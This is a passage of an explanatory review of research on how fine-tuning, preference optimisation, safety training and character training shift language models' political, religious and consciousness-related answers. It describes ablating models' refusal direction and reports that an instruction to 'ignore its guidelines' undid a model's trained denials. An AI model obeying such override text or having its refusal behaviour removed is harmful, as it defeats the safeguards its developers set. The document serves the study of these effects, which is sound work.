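Bhatia and colleagues suggest that Alpaca has this effect because synthetic instruction data tend to be overly agreeable, but this does not fully fit the results. An overly agreeable model would also agree to stopping immigration, an answer that counts as opposing immigration. One Qwen model trained on Alpaca instead rejected the idea and praised the diversity that immigrants bring.

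The shifts across topics look more like a set of opinions. In all four models, training on Alpaca raised support for abortion by 14 to 16 points and support for gender equality and LGBTQ+ rights by 8 to 23. It lowered support for the death penalty by 3 to 8 points, but moved support for progressive economic policy by no more than 6 in either direction. The models may have learned text-davinci-003's social attitudes along with its way of answering, though nobody has tested that here by training on the same tasks with a different model's answers.

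On race, the judge had to say whether an answer supported or opposed "racism". Training on Alpaca apparently raised support in all four models, by 6 to 13 points, but the judge probably sometimes counted support for fighting racism as support for racism itself. A later experiment in the same paper makes this almost certain, because training two models to prefer answers opposing racism raised their measured support for it by 17 and 18 points.

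### What preference optimisation adds

After SFT, Bhatia and colleagues continued training with two standard preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, each with 60,908 pairs of better and worse answers. They compared three methods. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the classic form of RLHF. DPO minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)]\big),\qquad \rho(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

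averaged over the dataset. Here $y_w$ is the chosen answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the SFT model. The quantity $\rho(y)$ is the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of an answer $y$, and $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) drops the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

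It divides each answer's log-probability by the answer's length, $|y|$, so that long answers aren't at a disadvantage, and trains the model to score the chosen answer above the rejected one by a margin $\gamma$.

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference optimisation on the standard datasets produced "minimal to no value drift". That is fair for abortion, where no stance moved by more than 13 points with UltraFeedback, compared with 73 during SFT. But it understates the shift on climate change, where support for action rose by 20 points under PPO and 27 under SimPO, with almost all of the gain coming from neutral answers. SFT on WildChat had raised neutral answers on climate by 25 points in the small Llama model, so preference training may have undone most of the effect of SFT on this topic.

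They attribute the small changes to a small value gap in standard preference data, meaning that the chosen and rejected answers usually take the same stance. They measure the gap as the straight-line distance between the two answers' stance scores. Suppose a rejected answer scores 0.10 for support, 0.80 for neutral and 0.10 for oppose. If the chosen answer scores 0.15, 0.75 and 0.10, the distance is only 0.07. If it scores 0.90, 0.10 and 0, the distance is 1.07, out of a possible 1.41. In both standard datasets, most pairs had a gap near zero because the better answer was typically better in style or tone. Training on such pairs changes how the model writes without steadily pushing its stance towards one side.

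To test this, the researchers built a dataset with a large gap in stance between the chosen and rejected answers. They took 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics from the standard datasets and had another model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, write one answer in favour and one against for each prompt. In one version of the dataset the supportive answer was always the chosen one, and in the other the opposing answer was. The next table shows how far the chosen stance rose in the small Llama model after SFT on WildChat, in percentage points.

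| Method | Chosen stance | Immigration | Religion and spirituality | Abortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Support | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| PPO | Oppose | +8 | +5 | +1 |
| DPO | Support | +53 | +43 | +84 |
| DPO | Oppose | +46 | +38 | +90 |
| SimPO | Support | +15 | +9 | +43 |
| SimPO | Oppose | +2 | 0 | 0 |

Preference training can make a neutral SFT model take a side when the responses in each preference pair differ in stance. DPO could produce an assistant that spoke in favor of religious belief or one that spoke against it, starting from the same model and using the same 9,453 prompts.

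The paper's main text mistakenly gives 0.46 as the rise in support for immigration after DPO training on opposing answers. The full results in the appendix show that opposition rose by 0.46 and support fell by 0.06. These results also weaken Bhatia and colleagues' claim that DPO strongly amplifies a stance the model already takes but only partly instils one it rarely takes. The claim fits immigration reasonably well. On abortion, however, the model was opposed in at least 90% of its answers after training, though almost all of them had been neutral before, and on the death penalty opposition rose by 81 points.

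Bhatia and colleagues attributed the differences between the methods to their formulas. PPO explicitly penalises moving away from the SFT model, and when they weakened that penalty, the model's views moved more. For SimPO they suspected the margin, but changing it made little difference. The learning rate (the size of each training step) may be a simpler explanation for part of the gap. Following common practice for each method, they used a rate of 0.00001 for DPO and 0.0000005 for the other two, so DPO took steps twenty times larger over the same number of epochs. In the appendix, support for immigration is still rising at the end of the SimPO run, although in the main text it peaks about a third of the way through. Training for longer or with a higher learning rate might have moved the model's views a good deal further under SimPO.

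The finding that PPO preserves a model's views also depends on where training starts. In models already trained with SFT on Alpaca, the appendix shows PPO raising opposition to religion by 50 points and opposition to immigration by 37. Those figures are hard to trust because the paper reports identical changes for a Llama model and a Qwen model, so at least one set must be a mistake.

These shifts don't appear to come from a loss of general ability. The small Llama model scored 54% on MMLU, the general knowledge test, after SFT on WildChat and about 55% after either version of DPO. But the synthetic data covered all 11 test topics at once, so these runs can't show whether training on one topic changes views on another. They do show that preference optimisation easily sets a model's views when the data contain them. A developer who adds a few opinionated pairs to a large dataset would be relying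 on the rest of the data to dilute their effect.

### A rise in agreement with Christianity

The evidence on religion so far concerns a broad stance towards belief and spirituality. *TuCo*, by a group at Oxford, has a result about one religion in particular. Its method needs both the base model and the fine-tuned model. At each layer, the researchers split what the fine-tuned model computes into what the base model's layer would have added and the difference that fine-tuning made. They then turned that difference up or down:

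$$x_{l+1}=x_l+f_{\text{base}}(x_l)+\alpha\left[f_{\text{tuned}}(x_l)-f_{\text{base}}(x_l)\right]$$

Here $x_l$ is the model's internal activity on reaching layer $l$, and each $f$ is what that layer adds to it. Setting $\alpha=1$ gives the ordinary fine-tuned model, and $\alpha=0$ gives the base model. If the base layer would add 2 to some number and the tuned layer would add 3, setting $\alpha=1.25$ adds 3.25. The change is temporary, as in steering, but it exaggerates everything that fine-tuning did at once instead of acting along a single direction.

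The researchers varied $\alpha$ between 0.75 and 1.25 in nine open models with up to 13 billion weights. They tested 23 traits and views, with 1,000 yes-or-no questions on each, and recorded which answer the model assigned a higher probability. In most of the models, agreement with Christianity rose gradually as $\alpha$ increased. In Llama 2 13B, strengthening the fine-tuning by 25% raised agreement by 24%.

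They infer that Christian beliefs are strongly represented in the fine-tuning data. Nobody outside Meta can check this directly, because the data for Llama 2 are partly private. The result also has other possible explanations. One is that fine-tuning makes models agreeable, so exaggerating the effects of fine-tuning makes them endorse whatever they read. Balanced questions easily control for the simplest version of this. If "no" is the Christian answer to half of them, a model that always says yes scores 50%.

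Many statements that a Christian would accept are about forgiveness, charity or hope, and an assistant trained to be kind may accept them without leaning towards Christianity in any other way. This subtler explanation is harder to rule out. The instructions could add to the effect, because the researchers told the model, in the format they list for Llama 2, to be "helpful, respectful and honest" and to give answers that are "positive in nature". Fine-tuning teaches a model to obey such instructions, so exaggerating it could well make the model more positive about religion, among other things. The researchers also report similar patterns for many other traits, which suggests that at least some of the effect is general.

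The researchers also asked about Judaism, Buddhism, Confucianism and Taoism, which helps to tell these explanations apart. For each religion, they chose the value of $\alpha$ that most increased agreement on some of the questions and tested it on the rest. In Llama 2 13B, agreement rose by an average of 5.2 percentage points across the five religions, or 26 points in total. If the 24% for Christianity is also in percentage points, measured from the ordinary fine-tuned model, then Christianity accounts for nearly all of the total and the other four gained about half a point each on average. That would be evidence against a general tendency to agree with religious statements.

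It wouldn't settle the matter. The model might already have agreed with almost every Buddhist or Confucian statement, leaving no room for a rise, and the calculation no longer works if the 24% is a relative increase. A better test would add secular statements about kindness and statements of distinctively Christian doctrine, such as the resurrection. If agreement rose on the resurrection but not on secular kindness, Christian content in the data would be the much more plausible cause.

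The effect may also be hard to notice in conversation. *TuCo* prints free-form answers from the smaller Llama 2 7B at three settings of $\alpha$. The model hedged or declined at all three when asked about strict immigration policies and gun ownership, and answered yes at all three when asked about a social safety net. These few examples are all political, but they give no sign that a 25% change in $\alpha$ makes a hedging assistant argue for a position. The direction of the effect on religion is also uncertain, since Kim and colleagues' work on safety training, described in the next section, seems to show the opposite effect on belief in God.

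### What remains inside a neutral model

Training that makes a model's answers neutral might remove its partisan tendencies or only hide them. Tam compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after alignment training to find out which. Alignment training here means everything Meta did to turn the base model into an assistant, including several rounds of supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling (generating several answers and training on the best) and direct preference optimization.

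The base model wrote in whatever voice the prompt implied. It continued "The Heritage Foundation promotes..." in the conservative think tank's own words, and used "we" when continuing a sentence about the American Civil Liberties Union. It called Medicare for All "a disaster for the American people" and Donald Trump's presidency a disaster for the environment. These statements don't fit together as opinions, but they are good predictions of how such sentences tend to continue. The instruction-tuned model described each subject from an outsider's point of view, usually with a numbered list.

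Tam then measured each prompt's position along a partisan direction at layer 18, with positive scores on the Republican side. Across the 84 prompts, scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25 in the base model and from −0.01 to 0.39 in the tuned model, and the standard deviation fell from 0.24 to 0.07. Tam had fitted this direction to politicians' tweets using the tuned model so, as Tam acknowledges, a positive score in the base model can't be read as a Republican lean. The tuned model's scores do vary less along this direction, but the direction may be a weaker measure of partisanship in the base model.

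To see what lay behind the scores, Tam trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a large learned dictionary. This dictionary had 32,768 features, of which 64 could be active at once. Tam ranked the features by how well they separated the parties, read the 30 tweets that most strongly activated each of the top ones, and picked out five with recognisable political content: attacks on Joe Biden, progressive legislation, Republican opposition, crime and inflation, and social justice. These features were sometimes active in the base model, but in the tuned model all five were at exactly zero on all 84 prompts.

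The feature labels are rough. In the base model, the social justice feature responded to prompts about abortion and the ACLU, but also to prompts about a healthy breakfast, retirement savings and buying a car. The tuned model used far fewer features overall, 244 across all the prompts compared with 706 in the base model, and only one of the 20 most partisan features. The fact that the five policy features were inactive is therefore part of a much broader change in how the model handles a prompt. The prompt format may explain some of this change. The tuned model's replies mostly start afresh instead of continuing the sentence, which suggests that it received the prompts as chat messages. If so, the same markers surrounded every prompt, and this alone could make the model's internal activity more uniform.

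The tuned model's scores averaged 0.17, on the Republican side, although its text was balanced. Tam traced about two thirds of that average to a constant that the autoencoder had absorbed from the politicians' tweets. Most of the rest came from a single feature that responded to numbered points, citations and a formal, investigative tone. In the tweets that activated it most, Republicans used this format far more often than Democrats. A model that has learned to answer in lists can therefore look slightly Republican on this measure because of its style, and anyone who uses such a direction to monitor fine-tuning could mistake this for a change in its politics.

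The last experiment tested whether the political features still had any effect. Tam pushed both models along individual features while they completed 12 of the prompts. A strong push along the anti-Biden feature made the base model write that federal diversity programmes were "a joke", and a strong push along the progressive feature made it call them a moral imperative. In both cases, the tuned model described what the programmes were designed to do. Tam concludes that alignment training leaves the partisan structure in place but cuts its connection to the model's output.

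"Cuts" may be too strong a word. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, steering the same tuned model along the full partisan direction reversed its stance on Medicare for All. The two results may differ only in the size of the push. In the newer experiment, the strongest push along the anti-Biden feature moved the partisan score by about 1.5, while an equally strong setting on the full direction moved it by 12. The base model responded to the smaller push, so the tuned model is clearly more resistant, but a connection that a larger push can restore has only been weakened. The two experiments agree on the main point, that the tuned model can still write partisan text, since steering could hardly draw such text from a model that had lost the ability to write it.

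Tam studied one fairly small model, and Meta's training mixed several methods, so the comparison can't show which of them produced the neutrality. SFT is a good candidate, since it produced neutral answers within the first tenth of the run in Bhatia and colleagues' models. Other developers use different data and methods, and some may want their assistants to sound opinionated. But if neutrality in other models is also a learned way of answering that leaves partisan material intact, later fine-tuning could make a model partisan just by disturbing its habit of not taking sides, without teaching it any politics.

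## Safety training, denial of consciousness and belief in God

Most chatbots deny being conscious when asked, because developers train them to. A chatbot that claims to have feelings can reinforce some users' delusions, and people may trust it too much or let it influence them in harmful ways. According to Live Science's *If AI thinks it's conscious, it's more likely to believe in vampires* (2026), AI companies have widely adopted controls on such claims. Kim and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, studied whether this training also changes what models say about God, ghosts and animals.

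People who readily see minds in animals and objects also tend to hold more spiritual and supernatural beliefs, perhaps because gods and spirits are themselves unseen minds. A model trained on human writing could learn the same association, so the researchers had reason to suspect that training it to deny its own mind might weaken its belief in other minds, including gods and spirits.

### Three versions of each model

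Kim and colleagues questioned Meta's Llama 3 8B and Google's Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, all small instruction-tuned models released in 2024. They tested each model in three conditions. In the baseline condition, the model was unmodified. For safety ablation, they removed the internal direction associated with refusing harmful requests. For consciousness steering, they kept that direction and added another associated with claims to be conscious.

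To find the consciousness direction, they took 3,096 questions and answers that another team had released. In some of the answers a model affirms that it is conscious, and in others it denies it ("As a large language model I am not sentient"). They averaged the model's internal activity over each group and divided the difference by its length:

$$\hat{v}=\frac{\mu_{\text{affirm}}-\mu_{\text{deny}}}{\lVert\mu_{\text{affirm}}-\mu_{\text{deny}}\rVert}$$

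Here $\mu_{\text{affirm}}$ and $\mu_{\text{deny}}$ are the two averages, and $\hat{v}$ is a direction of length 1. While the model answered, they added $c\,\hat{v}$ to its activity at one layer, where $c$ sets the strength of the steering.

The researchers considered only steering settings that raised the model's ratings of its own mind by 2 to 7 points out of 10, and favoured those with larger effects. The rise in those ratings under steering is therefore by design, and only the changes in other answers are findings. They also report that steering had about twice the effect of ablation, but this means little because a smaller $c$ would have reduced the effect of steering.

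### What changed

The table shows the averages for the three models, with the human averages that the paper gives for comparison.

| Question | Scale | Baseline | Safety ablation | Consciousness steering | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in God | 1 to 6 | 4.58 | 4.81 | 5.01 | |
| Supernatural belief, 13 items | 0 to 3 | 1.20 | 1.63 | 2.11 | |
| Life after death | −1 to +1 | −0.73 | −0.07 | +0.53 | +0.61 |
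| The model's own mind | 0 to 10 | 2.17 | 4.77 | 7.04 | |
| Minds of chatbots | 0 to 10 | 2.41 | 4.39 | 6.95 | 2.57 |
| Minds of other technology | 0 to 10 | 1.88 | 3.66 | 6.82 | 1.86 |
| Minds of natural things, such as the wind | 0 to 10 | 2.26 | 4.33 | 6.99 | 2.36 |
| Minds of animals | 0 to 10 | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 | 6.25 |
| Minds of humans | 0 to 10 | 7.00 | 7.57 | 7.11 | |

Belief in God changed less than most of the other answers. Ablation raised it by 0.23 points, about 5% of the scale, and the unaltered models already leaned towards belief. Answers about life after death changed much more. That question allows only yes or no, scored +1 and −1, so the unaltered models' score of −0.73 means they gave "yes" a probability of about 13%. Ablation raised this to 46% and steering to 76%, close to the 80% of Americans who say yes.

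The paper reports supernatural belief on two different scales. The methods section and one supplementary table describe a scale from 0 to 4, on which the baseline is 1.90 and the two interventions add 0.50 and 0.79. The questionnaire and another table describe a scale from 0 to 3, on which the baseline is 1.20. This narrower scale matches the results in the main text. Different scoring of the same four answers can't explain the gap between the baselines. The wider scale gives one extra point to each answer on the "exists" side, so a baseline 0.70 higher would need 70% of the answers to be on that side. The average on the narrower scale would then be at least 1.40. The tables may treat "don't know" answers differently or come from different runs. Both show belief rising under both interventions, so only the size of the increase is uncertain.

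Kim and colleagues also tested general knowledge and theory of mind, the ability to work out what characters in a story know or want. Ablation left all four test scores within 1.5 percentage points of the baseline. Steering lowered performance more than the abstract suggests. Accuracy on HI-ToM, which tests reasoning about what characters believe about one another's beliefs, fell from 40.5% to 33.7%, a statistically significant drop.

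### A general tendency to say yes

The consciousness direction separates claims of consciousness from denials, but it also separates answers that affirm something from answers that reject it. Adding the direction could therefore make a model more likely to say yes to almost anything.

On a scale where 2 means "probably does exist", baseline scores for individual supernatural items ranged from 0.84 for vampires to 1.82 for hypnotism. After steering, all 13 items scored between 2.05 and 2.16. The steered models rated vampires about as likely to be real as hypnotism, though hypnotism is an established practice and vampires are fictional. Their ratings of how much mind different things have also clustered, at around 7 out of 10. Gemma 2 2B attributed more mind to mountains, trees and the wind (7.36) than to humans (6.79).

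The models could still have a general tendency to say yes even though the average for humans held steady. Humans started at 7.00, so a push towards 7 on every question would leave their score unchanged. The average also combines opposite changes, since steering raised the human score by 0.67 points in Llama and lowered it by 0.88 in Gemma 2 9B.

The models rated themselves much as they rated chatbots in all three conditions, and steering raised chatbots and other technology far above human ratings but animals much less. Kim and colleagues suggest an "AI-centric bias" and even a degree of self-referential processing. But steering also put natural things, such as the wind, slightly further above human ratings than it put chatbots. A similar ceiling may explain the smaller effect on animals, which began closer to 7 than any of these and so had less room to rise.

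Kim and colleagues report that happiness, satisfaction, hope and optimism all improved under steering. A tendency to agree with every statement doesn't fully explain this either, because the hope questions in the General Social Survey (GSS) include gloomy statements, such as "I hardly ever expect things to go my way", and a model that agreed with everything would agree with those too. Kim and colleagues suggest that suppressing claims of consciousness may give models negative psychological dispositions. A simpler explanation is that the consciousness direction also makes answers more cheerful and affirming, which would fit affirmative answers about an inner life such as those in the dataset. If so, the steered models answer more positively about God for much the same reason that they answer more positively about their own prospects.

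The results of safety ablation are more convincing, because the models' scores still differed between items. After ablation, hypnotism scored 2.00 and the Loch Ness monster 1.35, and humans scored almost twice as high as machines on having a mind. Scores may still have drifted upward in general, since the human score rose in all three models, by as much as 1.32 points in Gemma 2 2B. The average rise wasn't statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval (−0.53 to +1.50) doesn't rule out a considerable one.

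The pattern after ablation also fits poorly with the theory that supernatural belief rises because the model attributes minds to more things. On that theory, belief in ghosts and communication with the dead should have risen the most. They rose by 0.35 and 0.40 points, while belief in crystal healing and astrology, which don't obviously involve a mind, rose by 0.51 and 0.53. Belief in witches and vampires rose more than any of these, by about 0.7 points each.

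Ablation could also have worked by making the models more willing to take a side. The example prompt for the GSS questions tells the model that it may "decline by selecting the neutral option" if it has reservations. A model trained to refuse some requests may do so more readily than one whose refusal direction has been removed. This may explain part of the rise in belief in God, which is larger in this format than in the main experiment. On a scale from −1 to +1, belief rises from a baseline of +0.03 to +0.33 with ablation and +0.52 with steering, compared with +0.58 for people.

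### How human the answers became

The paper's title claims that the intervention "restores human beliefs and values". The evidence is that the KL divergence between the models' answers and those of US respondents across the 95 GSS questions fell by 0.31 nats under ablation and 0.83 under steering. Kim and colleagues state that steering brought the larger improvement in every domain, but in their supplement ablation is slightly ahead on values, by 1.48 to 1.42.

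A model also scores better on this measure when it becomes less certain. On life after death, the baseline is about 1.15 nats from the human answers. Replacing the model with a coin toss would cut the distance to 0.20 nats, which is over 80% of the possible improvement. Steering did better than a coin toss on this question, moving the models well past 50% and almost to the human figure. But an average over 95 questions doesn't show how often steering did better than a coin toss.

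Steering moved the models' ratings of minds further from human ratings. The next table gives the average gap between the two across animals, chatbots, other technology and natural things.

| | Baseline | Safety ablation | Consciousness steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.4 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.9 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.2 | 1.0 | 3.4 |

Ablation moved the two Gemma models' ratings closer to human ratings, but steering moved all three models' ratings further away. People attribute far more mind to animals than to cars and televisions, and the steered models' ratings largely lost that distinction. Only the Gemma models lowered the baseline average for animals, because Llama's rating of 6.23 was almost the same as the human one.

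### Whether denying consciousness causes the rest

A safety-ablated model differs from one that never had safety training. It keeps everything else it learned in training, and removing the refusal direction may also change answers that safety training never affected. Kim and colleagues describe ablation as a way to simulate the absence of safety training, but their experiment doesn't directly show that "safety fine-tuning suppresses belief in God". That would require questioning copies of a model saved before and after safety training.

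They also acknowledge that they haven't tested whether claims of consciousness link safety training to the other views, though their results for individual models give some indication. Each cell shows the score at baseline, after ablation and under steering.

| | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own consciousness (0 to 10) | 5.34, 6.29, 7.61 | 1.88, 7.56, 7.28 | 0.00, 0.15, 5.98 |
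| Belief in God (1 to 6) | 4.13, 4.66, 4.41 | 5.00, 5.00, 5.00 | 4.55, 4.82, 5.48 |
| Supernatural belief (0 to 3) | 1.73, 1.95, 2.06 | 1.10, 1.82, 2.01 | 0.78, 1.12, 2.27 |
| Minds of animals (0 to 10) | 6.23, 6.63, 7.35 | 3.02, 5.99, 8.04 | 2.92, 4.12, 7.21 |

Claims of consciousness do not seem to drive belief in God, since the two did not consistently rise together. Ablation raised Gemma 2 2B's rating of its own consciousness by nearly 6 points but left its belief in God at 5.00. In Gemma 2 9B, ablation barely affected the model's claims about its own consciousness but increased its belief in God, the supernatural and the minds of animals. Ablation also increased Llama's belief in God more than steering did, although steering made Llama claim more consciousness.

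Supernatural belief fits the theory a little better, since ablation raised it most in the model whose claims of consciousness rose most. Gemma 2 9B did become more willing to call itself an agent, from 0.05 to 3.37, so a broader idea of having a mind could still play a part. Three models are too few to settle the matter, but these figures make it unlikely that the refusal direction affects belief in God mainly through claims of consciousness.

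### Changes inside Llama

Kim and colleagues also compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B to see how training had changed their internal directions. They built directions for consciousness, social reasoning, refusing harmful requests, and saying that non-human things have minds, then measured the angle between the refusal direction and each of the others. Unrelated directions are about 90° apart. If the angle is wider, moving towards one direction means moving away from the other.

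The angle between refusal and mind attribution grew from 100° in the base model to 110° in the tuned one. The angle between refusal and consciousness grew from 94° to 100°, while the angle between refusal and social reasoning stayed at 86°. The researchers argue from these measurements that safety training teaches a model to treat talk of minds as if it were compliance with a harmful request.

Refusals and denials both contain negative phrases, such as "I can't" and "I don't think", and this alone might have pushed the directions apart. The placebo test answers that objection quite well, because a direction built from questions about physical qualities, such as a robot's durability, showed no significant shift relative to refusal. The change in Llama therefore seems to concern minds in particular.

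The placebo test doesn't rule out the possibility that steering makes the model more likely to say yes to any question, because the researchers applied the test only to internal directions, not to a steered model's answers. They could check this with questions they have already written. If a steered model also gave higher ratings for durability, that would suggest a general tendency to agree.

The shifts are also modest. The mind-attribution direction is at 110° to the refusal direction, so one step along it moves the activity about a third of a step back along the refusal direction. A step along the consciousness direction, at 100°, moves it back about a sixth of a step. Kim and colleagues treated Llama's 32 layers as separate measurements when calculating significance, but each layer builds on the one before, so the evidence is weaker than their p-values suggest. They left out the Gemma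 models because they didn't have the base versions, though Google has published them. Comparing a base model with its tuned version captures the effects of all the assistant training, so it can't show that the safety part caused the rotation.

### Where the denials come from

Šekrst (2026) responds to the steering experiment in *Who Put the I in AI?*, arguing that a direction built from claims and denials of consciousness represents the tendency to make that kind of claim. Adding the direction therefore shows that a claim depends on the internal activity that produces such claims, but not that it depends on any conscious state. Kim and colleagues don't argue that their models are conscious, so the criticism mainly limits what others can conclude from the results.

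Šekrst also put the same questions to OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, after each stage of its training, a comparison that ablation can't replace. The table gives the share of answers that asserted or denied an inner life when the question had no special framing.

| Stage | Asserted | Denied |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30.0% | 41.2% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 25.2% | 44.0% |
| After preference optimisation | 12.4% | 61.2% |
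| Finished assistant | 8.0% | 58.8% |

Supervised fine-tuning taught the model how to word its denials but hardly changed how often it made them. Preference optimisation then halved its assertions of consciousness. The denials were easy to undo. When Šekrst told the finished model to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it asserted consciousness in 19 of 25 answers. Without the markers that normally show the model it is in a chat, the rate of assertions on the original questions returned to 32.4%.

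Some of the changes in religious answers may have a more direct explanation in the training data. The phrase "I don't have feelings" appears about 175 times per billion tokens in OLMo's supervised fine-tuning data, compared with about 3 in the web text that Šekrst used to represent earlier training. "I don't have personal opinions" appears 224 times per billion tokens in the fine-tuning data, compared with 0.04 in the web text. If models learn to disclaim feelings and opinions from the same sort of examples, a question such as "Do you believe in life after death?" could trigger a learned disclaimer without involving the concept of mind. This wouldn't explain lower ratings for the minds of cows, because those ratings don't call for a personal belief. OLMo's data may also differ from Meta's and Google's, and Šekrst didn't ask about religion.

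Other researchers have found that denial of consciousness is widespread and easy to shift. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) measured it in 115 commercially available models. It describes denial-prone models that avoided the vocabulary of consciousness in creative writing but kept returning to related themes, such as erasure and in-between spaces. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) attributes the denials to refusal training and reports that preference training on answers that affirm internal states counteracted them. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) reports that GPT, Claude and Gemini models described subjective experience when prompted to attend to their own processing. These findings make it plausible that larger models also have a learned habit of denial, but they don't show that shifting it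 would change what those models say about God.

### Why agreement with Christianity could rise

In *TuCo*, amplifying all the effects of fine-tuning made most models agree more with Christianity. Kim and colleagues found that removing one effect of fine-tuning made models express more belief in God. It seems odd that amplifying fine-tuning's effects and removing one of them would both make models more religious.

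Both results can be true, because fine-tuning includes much more than safety training. If training for kindness raises agreement with Christian statements, that effect could outweigh the loss of supernatural belief from safety training. The finished models' average of 4.58 out of 6 for belief in God is consistent with this, since it is far from atheism even after safety training. The questions also differ, since a model can endorse loving one's neighbour without asserting that God exists.

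The findings of Perez and colleagues (2023) suggest another way to reconcile the results. Šekrst cites them as showing that RLHF made models endorse claims of their own consciousness more strongly, and *TuCo* cites them as showing a rise in agreement with certain political and religious views. Perhaps the two do tend to move together, rising when developers train mainly for agreeable answers and falling once they also train models to deny consciousness. That would support the link that Kim and colleagues propose, although a general readiness to agree would also raise both.

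Both projects include Llama 3 8B, so researchers could test these explanations on one model. They could exaggerate its fine-tuning and ask the questions about God, vampires and consciousness, then apply safety ablation and ask about Christianity. If exaggerating the fine-tuning raised agreement with Christianity but lowered belief in God and claims of consciousness, the different questions would explain most of the conflict. If it raised belief in God but lowered claims of consciousness, the case for a strong link between the two would be much weaker.

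### Whose answers a model should match

Kim and colleagues argue that current training threatens pluralistic alignment, the aim of building AI that serves people with many different values. They say it makes models attribute minds mainly to humans, represent human beliefs less accurately and discuss religion and spirituality less well. They accept that developers might reasonably discourage belief in witches or werewolves, but argue that the line between acceptable and unacceptable beliefs is hard to draw.

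Their concern about animals matters most in practice. They cite Caviola and colleagues (2025), who asked models whether to give life-saving medicine to a sick human or a sick chimpanzee. The models gave more weight than people do to which patient had the greater cognitive capacity. If a model bases such choices on mental capacity, training that lowers its estimate of animals' mental capacity could change which patient it would save.

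The argument about religion is weaker, because it treats the average human answer as the target. If a model matched Americans' answers on life after death exactly, a user who asked five times would hear "yes" about four times and "no" once. That is useful for simulating a survey, but it doesn't serve a Hindu, a Catholic or an atheist who wants to discuss death. Each of them needs a model that can discuss their view accurately and explain other people's. Kim and colleagues didn't test this ability, because they questioned the models without asking them to adopt anyone's point of view. A model that answered "no" might still describe a believer's reasons well.

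The average also depends on whom researchers ask. The GSS covers the United States, and the human ratings of minds come from 500 US residents on an online panel who answered in mid-2023. Asking the same questions in Sweden or Nigeria would produce different averages. Averages also don't show which beliefs go together. *People who favor science over religious dogma are surprisingly open to believing* (Petrova, 2026) describes a survey in which people who preferred secular reasoning to religious authority often held magical or superstitious beliefs, provided they kept some connection to spirituality. A model could match the average belief in God and the average belief in ghosts while combining the two in a way that few people do.

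An assistant with millions of users could influence many of them by professing a religious belief, so there is a good case for it to stay neutral instead, setting out the main positions and letting users choose. But the unmodified models weren't neutral on life after death. They gave "no" a probability of about 87%, although the question allowed only yes or no. Bhatia and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on real conversations made free-form answers about religion and spirituality much more neutral, so an ordinary user might never see that answer.

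For some questions, accuracy is a better standard than neutrality or the human average. There is no good evidence for vampires or astrology, and a model shouldn't become more open to them because some people are. Accuracy is also a reason to raise the Gemma models' low ratings for animals, since Kim and colleagues point to abundant evidence that many animals have minds of some kind, but not to rate the wind at 7 out of 10. Accuracy is a less useful standard for questions about God or life after death, because people disagree about what would count as evidence. On those questions, neutrality seems the better default unless a user asks for help from within a particular faith.

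Developers can also train a model to express uncertainty about whether it is conscious instead of flatly denying it. According to Šekrst, Anthropic expresses this uncertainty in its published constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, and asks the model to hold the same uncertainty instead of asserting or denying consciousness. If the link that Kim and colleagues propose is real, teaching uncertainty should affect religious answers less than teaching denial. A developer could test this by training one copy of a model on each kind of answer and asking both about God.

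## Training a personality trait

Besides training an assistant to deny consciousness, many developers train it to be friendly, curious or funny, and some let users choose from several personalities. These traits concern how a model talks, so a developer might expect its opinions to remain unchanged. Researchers have carefully tested how such training affects factual accuracy and flattery, but have hardly tested its effect on religious and political views.

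### From a description to a character

A developer can train a trait by fine-tuning a model on dialogues that display it, or by rewarding answers that display it during reinforcement learning. The developer can also write a description of the character and have a model turn it into training dialogues. Companies publish few details about their methods, but Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) released a complete pipeline in *Open Character Training*. For each of 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic and loving ones, they wrote a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements. The humorous persona's constitution includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". They then trained three small instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, in two steps.

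In the first step, a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, was given the constitution and answered a set of prompts in character. The small model answered the same prompts without the constitution. DPO then trained the small model to prefer the larger model's answers to its own. The two sets of answers differ in character, but they also come from different models. If GLM 4.5 Air took a different stance on some political question among the prompts, the small model would learn that too. Training on a neutral persona would have shown how much of the change came from GLM 4.5 Air alone, but none of the 11 personas is neutral.

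In the second step, Maiya and colleagues had the newly trained model write 10,000 texts about itself, including encyclopedia-style biographies that covered its beliefs and values, and hold 2,000 conversations with itself. They then fine-tuned it on all of these. Unrelated views could easily enter at this step, because the model learns from claims that no person wrote or chose. In one conversation, a model trained to promote human flourishing speculated about where "our ultimate fulfillment" lies, which is close to a philosophical position. Maiya and colleagues don't report how often such claims appear.

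To measure the result, the researchers gave each model two traits and told it to adopt whichever it chose, without naming its choice. A judge model then guessed the choice from the answer. They repeated this 25,000 times with about 150 traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and ranked the traits by how often the model chose them. The average correlation between the three models' rankings was 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the loving persona, so the models had ended up with similar characters. Training also suppressed opposing traits, although the constitutions mostly describe desired ones.

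The new character persisted even when the original Llama model gave the first answer in a conversation and the trained model continued it. A classifier still recognised the persona with a score of 0.95 out of 1.

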